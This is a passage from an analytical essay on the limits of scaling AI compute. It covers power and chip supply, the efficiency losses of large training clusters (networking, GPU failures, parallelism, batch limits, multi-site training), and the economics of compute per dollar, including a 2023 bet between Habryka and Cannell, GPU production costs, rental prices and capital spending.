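For comparison, the IEA expects world electricity demand to grow 3.6% a year until 2030, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). By the IEA's figures, that adds about 125 gigawatts of average demand each year across all uses.

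Chips will probably limit the first part of the next tenfold increase. Memory and 3 nm wafers are already in short supply, and substantial new memory factories won't open until late 2027 or 2028, while developers can build a gigawatt datacenter in about two years. Power becomes a problem soon afterwards if growth stays fast. In its final year, the 2.5-year path would add more AI capacity than the IEA's expected growth in total electricity demand. The four-year path looks feasible for both chips and power. Its 220 gigawatts is close to what Ostrovsky's forecast implies if the US keeps half of the world's capacity.

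Neither power supply nor chip production could support a hundredfold increase in five years. It would take more power than all US power stations could produce in 2024, about 1,200 gigawatts, and more than three times as many chips as the EUV machines could make.

Over ten years, electric power is a tighter limit than lithography. Lithography would allow about four times the new capacity needed in the final year, or three times after replacing worn-out chips. But the added power would equal about 70% of the yearly growth in electricity demand that the IEA expects before 2030. Countries could build power stations faster than that forecast assumes, and developers have more alternatives to a grid connection than chipmakers have to an EUV machine.

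## Whether larger clusters give less compute per dollar

Cannell's second claim was that compute grows sublinearly with spending. As a formula, that means:

**useful compute = constant × dollars^a, with a below 1**

"Useful" compute counts only the operations that advance a training run, so it excludes the time GPUs spend waiting or repeating lost work. The cost covers the whole cluster, including its network and buildings. The table shows what different values of a would mean.

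| a | Compute from 10 times the money | Compute from 1,000 times the money | Money needed for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.95 | 8.9 times | 710 times | 1,400 times |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times | 500 times | 2,200 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 250 times | 5,600 times |
| 0.67 | 4.6 times | 100 times | 32,000 times |

Cannell was talking about the cost of each FLOP. People often confuse this with the diminishing returns of model quality to compute, where each extra FLOP improves the model less. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) assumes that the error that training could still remove falls with roughly the sixth root of compute, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it.

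### Switches and cables

Fast links inside a server or rack connect small groups of GPUs. Beyond that, GPUs communicate through network switches, each with a fixed number of ports. Engineers therefore stack the switches in layers, in a design called a fat tree. If every switch has k ports and the network runs at full speed throughout, L layers can connect up to 2 × (k/2)^L GPUs, and each GPU needs L cables and 2L − 1 switch ports. For 128-port switches, that gives:

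| Layers of switches | Largest cluster | Cables per GPU | Switch ports per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,192 GPUs | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 524,288 GPUs | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 34 million GPUs | 4 | 7 |

Growing a cluster from a few thousand GPUs to 100,000 requires a third layer of network switches, with 50% more cables and 67% more switch ports per GPU. Networking has brought in 15% to 20% of Nvidia's datacenter revenue in recent years, and by a 2023 rule of thumb, the links between servers make up about 20% of the cost of an AI supercomputer. If a two-layer network makes up 15% of a cluster's cost, adding a full third layer raises the cost per GPU by 8% to 10%.

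Meta avoided most of this expense by giving the upper layers of the network less bandwidth. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pods of 3,072 GPUs connected at full speed. Eight pods form a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, but the layer that joins them has only a seventh of the bandwidth. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta made this layer two and a half times as fast for its later clusters, which have more than 100,000 GPUs and span several buildings. By the same count of ports, the newer design needs about four per GPU instead of five, so the cost per GPU is about 5% higher than with a two-layer network.

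The extra cost also comes in steps, one for each new network layer. Each layer makes the largest possible cluster 64 times bigger, so even a full-speed network adds only about 5% to the cost per GPU, on average, for each tenfold increase in cluster size.

Distance also reduces performance. In Meta's large clusters, a message to another rack takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, a message to another zone of the same building takes 15 times as long, and one to another building takes 30 times as long. Developers have to place the work carefully so that most messages travel only a short distance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that assigning servers to a job at random can make it two to three times slower, even on a 512-GPU cluster. *When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) found that the same model and software could scale very differently depending on the network.

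### Failures

In ordinary training, all the GPUs have to finish each step together, so a single broken one can stop the whole run. If GPUs fail independently, then:

**time between interruptions = time between failures of one GPU ÷ number of GPUs**

Over 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. It traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The 419 interruptions work out to one every 5.8 years for each GPU. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million every three minutes.

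Measurements support the formula. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports that in Meta's research clusters, jobs on 8 GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures and jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours. The measured difference is 145-fold, and the formula predicts 128-fold.

A training run loses a share of its time equal to the recovery time divided by the time between interruptions. Recovery also gets slower as clusters grow. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta's software took 17 seconds to reconnect 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds to reconnect 98,000. A full restart of the larger cluster took up to ten minutes. They expected a failure every 18 minutes, which would leave only 44% of the time for training, compared with 95% to 97% on about 32,000 GPUs. Tripling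 the cluster would then give only about 1.4 times as much useful compute, which corresponds to an *a* near 0.3. This is the best evidence for Cannell's claim, but it applies only if developers keep restarting the whole cluster after each failure.

Meta's engineers instead divided the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the other 11 carry on. The whole cluster stops for about three minutes instead of ten, and Salpekar and colleagues calculate that useful time rises to 80%.

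Both percentages depend heavily on the failure rate, and the 18-minute estimate may be too pessimistic. The same paper reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in the 32,000-GPU job. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, would be interrupted only every 50 minutes.

| Time between failures on 100,000 GPUs | Useful time if everything restarts | Useful time if one group restarts |
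|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes (Meta's estimate) | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes (Llama 3's rate) | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes (rate in the 32,000-GPU job) | 80% | 93% |

The last column is slightly optimistic. In Meta's single full-scale test, the cluster stopped for about three minutes when a group failed and lost another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. The engineers traced half of the first delay to two faults. They had fixed one and found a solution for the other, but had not yet repeated the test.

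Better engineering has so far outpaced the growth in failures. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Meta had more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when it trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s. That is at least six times Llama 3's rate of interruptions per GPU. Restarts have become faster too. *MegaScale* (2024) reports that ByteDance cut the time to connect 2,048 GPUs from 1,047 seconds to under five, and connected more than 10,000 in under 30 seconds. Si and colleagues report that Meta's own communication software made start-up up to 11 times faster on 96,000 GPUs.

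### Splitting one model across more GPUs

Even without failures, GPUs lose time exchanging data. A training step processes one batch of tokens and then updates the model. If the batch stays the same size, adding GPUs gives each one less to calculate, but the communication doesn't shrink as fast. The size of this loss depends on how developers divide the work among the GPUs.

With data parallelism, several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model and process part of the batch. After every step, the groups combine their proposed changes to the model, and each group receives about two numbers per parameter. Doubling the number of groups halves the calculation each group does but doesn't change how much it receives, so communication doubles relative to calculation.

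Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices inside each layer of the model across GPUs. When developers split them by both rows and columns, the data each GPU receives falls with the square root of the number of GPUs. With four times as many GPUs, each one does a quarter of the calculation but receives half as much data, so the ratio of communication to calculation doubles. Because the GPUs have to exchange results at every layer, developers usually keep this method within a server or rack, where the links are fast.

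Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different set of layers, as on an assembly line. It needs little communication, but the later stages sit idle at the start of each step while they wait for work, and the earlier ones wait at the end. With p stages, and a batch cut into m pieces:

**idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)**

For example, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model with 16 pipeline stages. A simple pipeline of that length would be idle 32% of the time with the batch cut into 32 pieces, and 48% of the time with 16 pieces. Meta reduced the idle time by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers, which has the same effect as cutting the batch into more pieces. With eight groups per GPU, the idle share would be 5% for 32 pieces and 10% for 16.

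Those figures fit Meta's results when it doubled the cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs and kept the total batch the same. Each copy of the model then processed 16 text sequences per step instead of 32. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, and each GPU's speed fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s. Doubling the number of GPUs therefore gave about 1.86 times as much compute, which means a was about 0.9.

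Combining the three methods keeps the losses small until training runs become very large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s in eight-GPU servers and searched for the best combination for each size of run. Above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the threshold was about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The lower threshold is about 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

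Beyond that point, network bandwidth is the limit, and utilisation falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Ten times as many GPUs then give only 4.6 to 5.6 times as much compute, so a is between 0.67 and 0.75. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP on H100s would need about 9 to 11 times as many GPUs as a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, for five times as much compute.

### The minimum time per step

Developers can reduce these losses by using larger batches, which give each GPU more to do between exchanges. However, very large batches waste data. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how to improve the model, and averaging over more tokens reduces the noise, but only up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this approximation:

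**progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half the maximum possible progress. Tripling the batch size triples the compute per step but increases the progress by only 50%. Larger models also need more training tokens. If the critical batch size grows more slowly than the number of tokens, the run has to take more sequential steps.

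Each training step has a minimum duration because data has to pass through the model's layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers and a delay of at least nine microseconds for each matrix multiplication. Each layer requires two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, no matter how many GPUs share the work. Three months then allow about 2.2 billion steps. With four million tokens per step, the model can train on 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough data for a model with 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and under these assumptions adding GPUs can't take a three-month run past that limit.

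Epoch AI puts the same limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, a range that includes that figure but comes from different inputs. Epoch allows nine months and 60 million tokens per step, but assumes the delay for each layer is about ten times as long, because messages also have to travel between servers.

The limit for efficient training is much less certain than these calculations make it look, because it depends on a poorly known exponent, the rate at which the critical batch size grows with training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main results assume that it grows with the sixth root of compute. DeepSeek measured something closer to a cube root, which would raise the limit by five orders of magnitude, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that optimistic.

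Hardware has also improved since the simulation. Nvidia's Blackwell racks connect 72 GPUs with the kind of fast links used inside servers, compared with eight in an H100 server. In a version of the simulation where such links connect every H100, training stays efficient up to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 5 × 10³¹ if delays are also ten times shorter. The limit for current clusters is therefore probably between 2 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a range that includes Epoch AI's 2030 projection of 2 × 10²⁹.

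### Measured efficiency

The steepest measured losses in compute per GPU come from small models. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on up to 2,048 H100s. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, with the work per GPU held fixed, the speed per GPU fell by 37%. Sixteen times as many GPUs therefore gave ten times as much compute, so *a* was about 0.83. Power per GPU fell only from 658 to 620 watts, because GPUs use almost as much power while waiting, so compute per joule fell by about a third. Losses were worse when the total batch was fixed at only 32 examples, with utilisation falling from 40% on 16 GPUs to less than 15% on 256.

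These experiments exaggerate the problem for the largest runs, because each GPU does more calculation between exchanges when the model is bigger. The 37% drop also comes from a test that used only data parallelism, and Fernandez and colleagues found that adding tensor or pipeline parallelism could raise the speed.

For large models, utilisation shows no clear decline as clusters grow. ByteDance reached 55% utilisation on 12,288 GPUs with its MegaScale system, and kept a later run on 9,600 GPUs training 97% of the time for three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), which presents another training system, reports an average utilisation of 33% on clusters of 128 to 12,288 GPUs, with no loss of performance at the largest size. In Meta's test on 98,304 H100s, each GPU sustained about 450 trillion FLOP/s on a model with several trillion parameters.

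| System | GPUs | Utilisation | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, MegaScale | 12,288 | 55% | – |
| ByteDance, later run | 9,600 | – | 97% |
| BaGuaLu-2 | 128 to 12,288 | 33% on average | – |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 41% | over 90% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | – | 95–97% |
| Meta, full-scale test | 98,304 | 46% if 16-bit | 80% (calculated) |

Multiplying the last two columns gives about 37% for Llama 3 and 36% for the full-scale test. Meta therefore got almost the same useful compute from each GPU on a cluster six times as large. However, Salpekar and colleagues don't say what numerical precision the test used. If it used 8-bit numbers, the utilisation was only 23%, and the test was much less successful than it appears.

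Utilisation also varies for reasons unrelated to cluster size. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of 40% to 70% for the leading models, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reached only 21% on Nvidia's B300, or 18% including slow periods after restarts. At 21%, each B300 did about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s, only 18% more than each H100 did for Llama 3, although the B300's peak is 2.3 times as high. The models differ, so this comparison isn't a fair test of the chips, but it is consistent with Fernandez and colleagues' finding that faster processors help little without faster networks and more memory.

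### Training across several sites

Meta's full-scale test spread one run across four neighbouring buildings. Each copy of the model stayed inside one building, so only communication between copies used the slower links between buildings. Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several datacenters in 2023.

Training across a continent looks possible too. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joining datacenters across the US. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go around it, and each update needs two trips. This delay would limit a 300-day run to about 240 million updates, or 6 × 10³¹ FLOP at 60 million tokens per update. Bandwidth is a tighter limit. With one current high-end switch at each site, exchanging updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can install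 more switches and fibre, and Epoch AI expects links by 2030 to allow between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Sites can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a training method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Sites that combine changes every 100 steps send a hundredth as much data in total as sites that do so every step. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team let the copies train at their own pace. A central program combines the changes from whichever copies are ready, and a failed copy catches up later.

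This also limits the damage from failures. The team simulated how much useful work a cluster would do if each chip failed once a year on average:

| Simulated chips | One copy, full restarts | One copy, continues with fewer chips | 16 independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 86% |

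The simulated chips fail about six times as often as the GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3. A million GPUs as reliable as Meta's would have about as many failures per day as 170,000 simulated chips, so the first row is the most relevant to a million-GPU cluster.

The main doubt is whether models trained this way are as good as ordinarily trained ones at the largest scale. The Google team found similar quality, but its real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions. Salpekar and colleagues also saw no lasting harm from letting groups drop out and rejoin, but tested this on only 256 GPUs.

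### The cost of another factor of ten

The next table estimates what happens when a developer spends ten times as much on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Network costs depend on whether the developer adds a full fourth layer of switches or a thinner one. The estimates of useful time come from the Google simulation, adjusted for Llama 3's failure rate. The unfavourable case for GPU speed repeats the 7% loss that Meta saw when it doubled its cluster, and the worst case assumes bandwidth limits the whole expansion. The middle column is a rough judgment.

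| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable | Limited by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cost per GPU from the network | 3% | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Useful time kept | 99% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Speed per GPU kept | 100% | 90% | 79% | 56% |
| Compute from ten times the money | 9.6 times | 8.1 times | 6.4 times | 4.5 times |
| Value of a | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

These estimates leave out economies of scale. A large project can spread the costs of land, permits and software over more GPUs, and a large buyer may get better prices. But there is little sign that the biggest sites are cheaper. Amazon's New Carlisle datacenter cost somewhat more per gigawatt than Epoch AI's typical figure. Large operators seem to need less power for cooling, though this may reflect their experience more than their sites' size.

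Cannell was therefore probably right that scaling is sublinear, but the effect is small. In the middle case, a developer loses about 19% of the compute that linear scaling would provide, which the usual yearly improvement in compute per dollar of chip makes up for in about nine months. If the exponent a stayed at 0.91 for three orders of magnitude, a thousandfold increase in compute would cost about 2,000 times as much instead of 1,000 times, before any improvement in chips.

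The loss is even smaller for a company's total compute, because most of its work doesn't need one giant cluster. A company can serve more users by running more copies of a finished model, each on its own server or rack. Researchers can also run their experiments separately, and in one of Meta's research clusters, more than 40% of training jobs used a single GPU. A failure in one of these separate jobs doesn't interrupt the others, and none of them needs a fast network across the whole site. If the 19% loss applies only to the largest pretraining run, and that run uses 10% to 18% of the company's power, as Nesov's forecasts imply, the company loses about 2% to 3% of its total compute.

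Sublinear scaling could still limit the size of a single training run. A run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's would take 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, slightly above the limit for efficient training even if fast links connected every H100. A run 40 times larger still would reach the point where extra GPUs no longer help, unless engineers shorten the delays or researchers find ways to train well with larger batches.

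## What more compute costs and who can pay for it

Factories will build many more GPUs only if buyers can pay for them, which becomes much easier if compute gets cheaper. In 2023 Habryka offered to bet Cannell $1,000 at even odds that compute per dollar would improve faster than twofold every three years, for six years. That threshold is about 26% a year, or fourfold by spring 2029.

The offer came during an argument about Moore's law, the long trend towards packing more transistors into each chip. Cannell thought the trend was ending, and Habryka wanted to bet on compute per dollar instead. Cannell was open to this but first wanted to agree on which kind of FLOP to count, which chips, and what price, preferably a standard rental price that includes power. They never agreed on terms, so there was no bet. Cannell later thought he should have accepted a narrow bet on flagship GPUs, because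 the H100's price had risen as much as its speed, so it offered almost no more compute per dollar than the A100.

### The score so far

Cannell exaggerated, but he would have won on that comparison. Based on Epoch AI's figures, an H100 gave 27% more performance per dollar than an A100 at 2023 prices. The two chips came out a little over two years apart, so the gain was about 11% a year, less than half the rate Habryka needed.

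The next generation of chips helped Habryka. Epoch AI measures performance per dollar by dividing the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The trend from 2023 to 2025 is 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. From the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.7-fold, more than the 1.8-fold the bet required. Habryka would need growth of only about 12% a year from then on to win.

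But the choice of number precision can reverse the result. The table uses Epoch AI's chip prices and Nvidia's published speeds, and sets the H100's performance per dollar to 1.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $12,000 | $25,000 | $37,000 | $43,000 |
| 32-bit operations per dollar | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 8-bit operations per dollar | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Operations per dollar in the chip's shortest floating-point format | 0.3 (16-bit) | 1 (8-bit) | 3.4 (4-bit) | 4.4 (4-bit) |

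The B300 came out a little under three years after the H100, and the bet required compute per dollar to grow 1.9-fold in that time. Habryka wins easily if each chip is measured with the shortest number format it supports, loses if both are measured at 8 bits, and loses badly at 32 bits, where compute per dollar fell. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks 32-bit speed so that chips of different ages can be compared, but this measure leaves out most of what Nvidia has improved for AI.

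Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise the score. The B300 still scores well because it handles 4-bit numbers three times as fast as 8-bit ones. If only its 8-bit speed were counted, the 2.7-fold rise would shrink to about 2.2-fold, still above the bet's 1.8. As Cannell pointed out, gains from shorter numbers will soon run out, because four bits can be halved only twice more.

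Part of the rise also comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI prices these at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit. But Nvidia's chips alone improved about as fast, so including the Google and Amazon chips hardly affects the score.

The result is closer for whole clusters. Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4's cluster cost about $500 million, or $63,000 per H100-equivalent. Nesov estimates that the system at Abilene costs about $22,000 per H100-equivalent. Compute per dollar therefore improved 2.9-fold in about four years, while the bet required a 2.5-fold improvement over that time. Both costs are rough, and a 20% error in either could change who wins the bet. Compute per dollar has grown somewhat faster for training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, their compute has grown fivefold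 a year and their cost 3.5-fold, so each dollar has bought about 43% more compute every year.

Measured by rental prices, which Cannell prefers, Habryka was far ahead in early 2026 but then lost the lead. The next table's baseline is the $1 an hour that Aschenbrenner assumed for an A100 in 2022, equal to $3.17 for an H100-equivalent. The 2026 prices come from the compute trading platform Ornn, as reported by Tunguz (2026) in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* and by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news article.

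| Date | B200 rental, per hour | Per H100-equivalent | Improvement since 2022 | Required by the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | $2.31 | $0.91 | 3.5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Late April 2026 | $4.95 | $1.96 | 1.6-fold | 2.4-fold |
| September 2026 | $6.75 | $2.67 | 1.2-fold | 2.6-fold |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Habryka, because $1 an hour was probably a price for long commitments, while the later prices are for short rentals, which usually cost more. But prices have also improved little for customers with long contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier. So at the end of 2026, Habryka is ahead on chip prices, roughly level on clusters and behind on rentals, with more than two years left.

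### Learning curves

Making more of a product usually makes it cheaper. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost, the learning rate, each time cumulative output doubles:

**cost of a unit = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)**

At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost per unit by 20%, so a tenfold increase (3.3 doublings) cuts it by about half. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found an average rate of about 20% for seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Little of the learning carried over from one generation to the next, which is a problem for GPUs because Nvidia replaces its flagship every year or two.

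The long record for AI chips also fits a learning curve, but the fit doesn't show that making more chips lowered the cost of compute. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, or 1.2 doublings. At a 20% learning rate, compute per dollar would then rise 31% a year, close to the 32% that Epoch AI gives for the period since the early 2010s. However, some learning rate will fit whenever output grows steadily and cost falls steadily. New designs and smaller transistors would have made compute cheaper even if Nvidia had sold fewer chips.

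A single product is a better test, because its design stays the same. Nvidia's cumulative sales of H100s and H200s more than quadrupled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the price per chip fell from $30,000 to $26,000, or only about 6% for each doubling of cumulative sales.

Nvidia and its suppliers may still have learned a lot. Learning lowers the cost of making a chip, but in a shortage the price depends on what the most eager buyers will pay. The seller keeps the saving as profit until supply catches up with demand.

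### What a GPU costs to make

Nvidia's costs are indeed far below its prices. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives this breakdown:

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share of a $37,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 8% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Chips lost to packaging failures | $1,000 | 3% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 2% |
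| Power parts, board, assembly and testing | $500 | 1% |
| Total | $6,400 | 17% |

The estimate combines public reports with guesses about quantities that companies keep secret. For example, the cost of packaging failures could be from $420 to $1,700, because a failed package ruins the expensive dies and memory inside it.

Factories can still learn to waste fewer chips, but the breakdown shows that this would save buyers little. Epoch AI assumes that about 60% of the processor dies work. If every die and package worked, a B200 would cost about $1,360 less to make, which is a fifth of its production cost but less than 4% of its selling price.

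A lower profit margin would save buyers much more. At a price of $37,000, about 83% of what Nvidia charges for a B200 is gross profit, which has to cover research and software. Its margin on complete systems is lower, and Epoch AI puts the company-wide margin at about 73%. The next table shows how much a price cut would save a chip buyer and the owner of a whole datacenter. It uses the $38 billion up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and assumes that the site holds 340,000 B200s.

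| Nvidia's margin on the chip | Price | Compute per dollar of chips | Compute per dollar of datacenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | $37,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | $12,800 | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| 0% | $6,400 | 5.8 times | 1.4 times |

The gain for the datacenter is small because GPUs make up only about a third of its cost. The gain would be larger, up to the 2.5 times that Nesov allowed for, if Nvidia also cut its profit on networking and other server parts.

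As Nesov noted, cutting the profit margin on GPUs can increase compute per dollar only once. Even selling them at cost would provide less than one order of magnitude, and after that prices could fall only as fast as production costs. Google has already made part of this saving by designing its own chips. Its TPU v6e gives 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200 in Epoch AI's figures, largely because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

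A price cut also wouldn't produce more chips while packaging, memory and wafers are short. It would only lengthen the queue for GPUs or let resellers take the profit. High margins give Nvidia money to reserve factory capacity years ahead, so a cut might slow the growth in output.

### Rising prices in 2026

The costs of several components have risen sharply. By early 2026, contract prices for the ordinary memory in servers were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the parts, and some datacenter operators delayed or abandoned projects.

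Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52% of the cost of a GPU's components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. All three large suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and its EUV machines.

Packaging may also become more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says TSMC may raise its packaging prices by 20%, which TSMC had not confirmed as of October 2026. The increase would add only about $220 to the cost of a B200. Even if high-bandwidth memory doubled in price, Nvidia could absorb the extra $3,000 or so and still keep about three-quarters of the chip's price. Nvidia's component costs therefore can't explain large rises in GPU prices, though expensive memory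 elsewhere in the server explains part of the rise for complete systems.

Rental prices show the shortage more directly. An H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, although people in the industry had expected Blackwell to make H100s much cheaper to rent. According to a Chinese news item, 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, B200 rental prices then rose between May and November by 28% for short-term rentals, 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts. The smaller rise for longer contracts suggests that customers expect prices to fall again as supply grows.

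None of these figures is exact. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in the same week of October 2026, one index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a possible sign of weaker demand, a sudden surplus of servers that sellers were struggling to sell. If the surplus lasts, buyers could receive some of the savings that the shortage has kept from them, but chipmakers would have less reason to build factories.

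### How many more factors of ten

In 2024, compute grew mostly because buyers spent more. They spent about three times as much on AI chips as in 2023, and each dollar bought 23% more performance. The true rise in spending was slightly smaller, because Epoch AI has no figures for some chipmakers before 2024. In 2025, spending grew by 63%, from $120 billion to $196 billion, and performance per dollar grew by 91%. Better performance per dollar therefore contributed more than higher spending that year, but the gain came from the switch to Blackwell, and there is no reason to expect such a jump every year.

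Chips are only part of the cost of more compute. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Their plans for 2026, as listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. That is about 0.6% of world output and 2.3% of US output, up from 1.3% of US output in 2025. Some of the money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but the total also leaves out spending by other buyers.

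At constant prices, the four companies would have to spend $7.4 trillion a year, or 6% of world output, to get ten times as much compute. A hundredfold increase would take about 60% of world output, and a thousandfold increase would take about six times world output. Unless compute gets cheaper, more spending can add about one more order of magnitude.

With cheaper compute, the number of further orders of magnitude depends on the growth in spending and on the price trend:

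**orders of magnitude = log₁₀(growth in spending) + years × log₁₀(yearly growth in compute per dollar)**

Spending in the table starts at $740 billion in 2026 and rises to a limit of either 3% of world output ($3.6 trillion a year) or 10% ($12 trillion a year), with output constant at $120 trillion.

| Growth in compute per dollar | 3% of output, by 2031 | 10% of output, by 2031 | 3% of output, by 2036 | 10% of output, by 2036 |
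|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 26% a year (the bet's threshold) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 40% a year (Nesov's rate for whole systems) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 49% a year (chips alone since 2023) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Even the most generous case falls just short of another thousandfold increase within ten years. World economic growth of 3% a year would add about 0.1 orders of magnitude by 2036, but starting from Epoch AI's figure of nearly $1 trillion a year for all AI infrastructure would subtract about as much. The bottom row is also optimistic for whole datacenters, because buildings and power equipment don't improve as fast as chips.

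But much of the growth has come since the 2023 argument. Nvidia's quarterly output in October 2026 was about 70 times its 2022 level, so a thousandfold increase over 2022 needs only another factor of 14, or about 1.15 orders of magnitude. Buyers could afford that by 2031 if spending reached 3% of world GDP and compute per dollar improved only at the rate Habryka bet on.

Compute could not keep growing at its recent pace for long. If it grows 2.5-fold a year and compute per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending has to grow by 68% a year. Spending would then pass 3% of world output in about three years and 10% in a little over five. If compute per dollar improves by only 26% a year, spending has to double every year and would reach 10% in about four years.

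### Whether AI can earn the money back

Investors will pay for this only if they expect to earn it back. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and they want a return of 15% a year, similar to what SemiAnalysis reports for companies that rent out GPUs. If spending is the same each year, yearly revenue must then be about one and a half times that spending, plus running costs. Spending $740 billion a year would require about $1.1 trillion of revenue, and spending at the 3% and 10% limits would require $5.4 trillion and $18 trillion. Revenue of $18 trillion is 30% of what the world pays for labour, so it is plausible only if AI can do a large part of human work.

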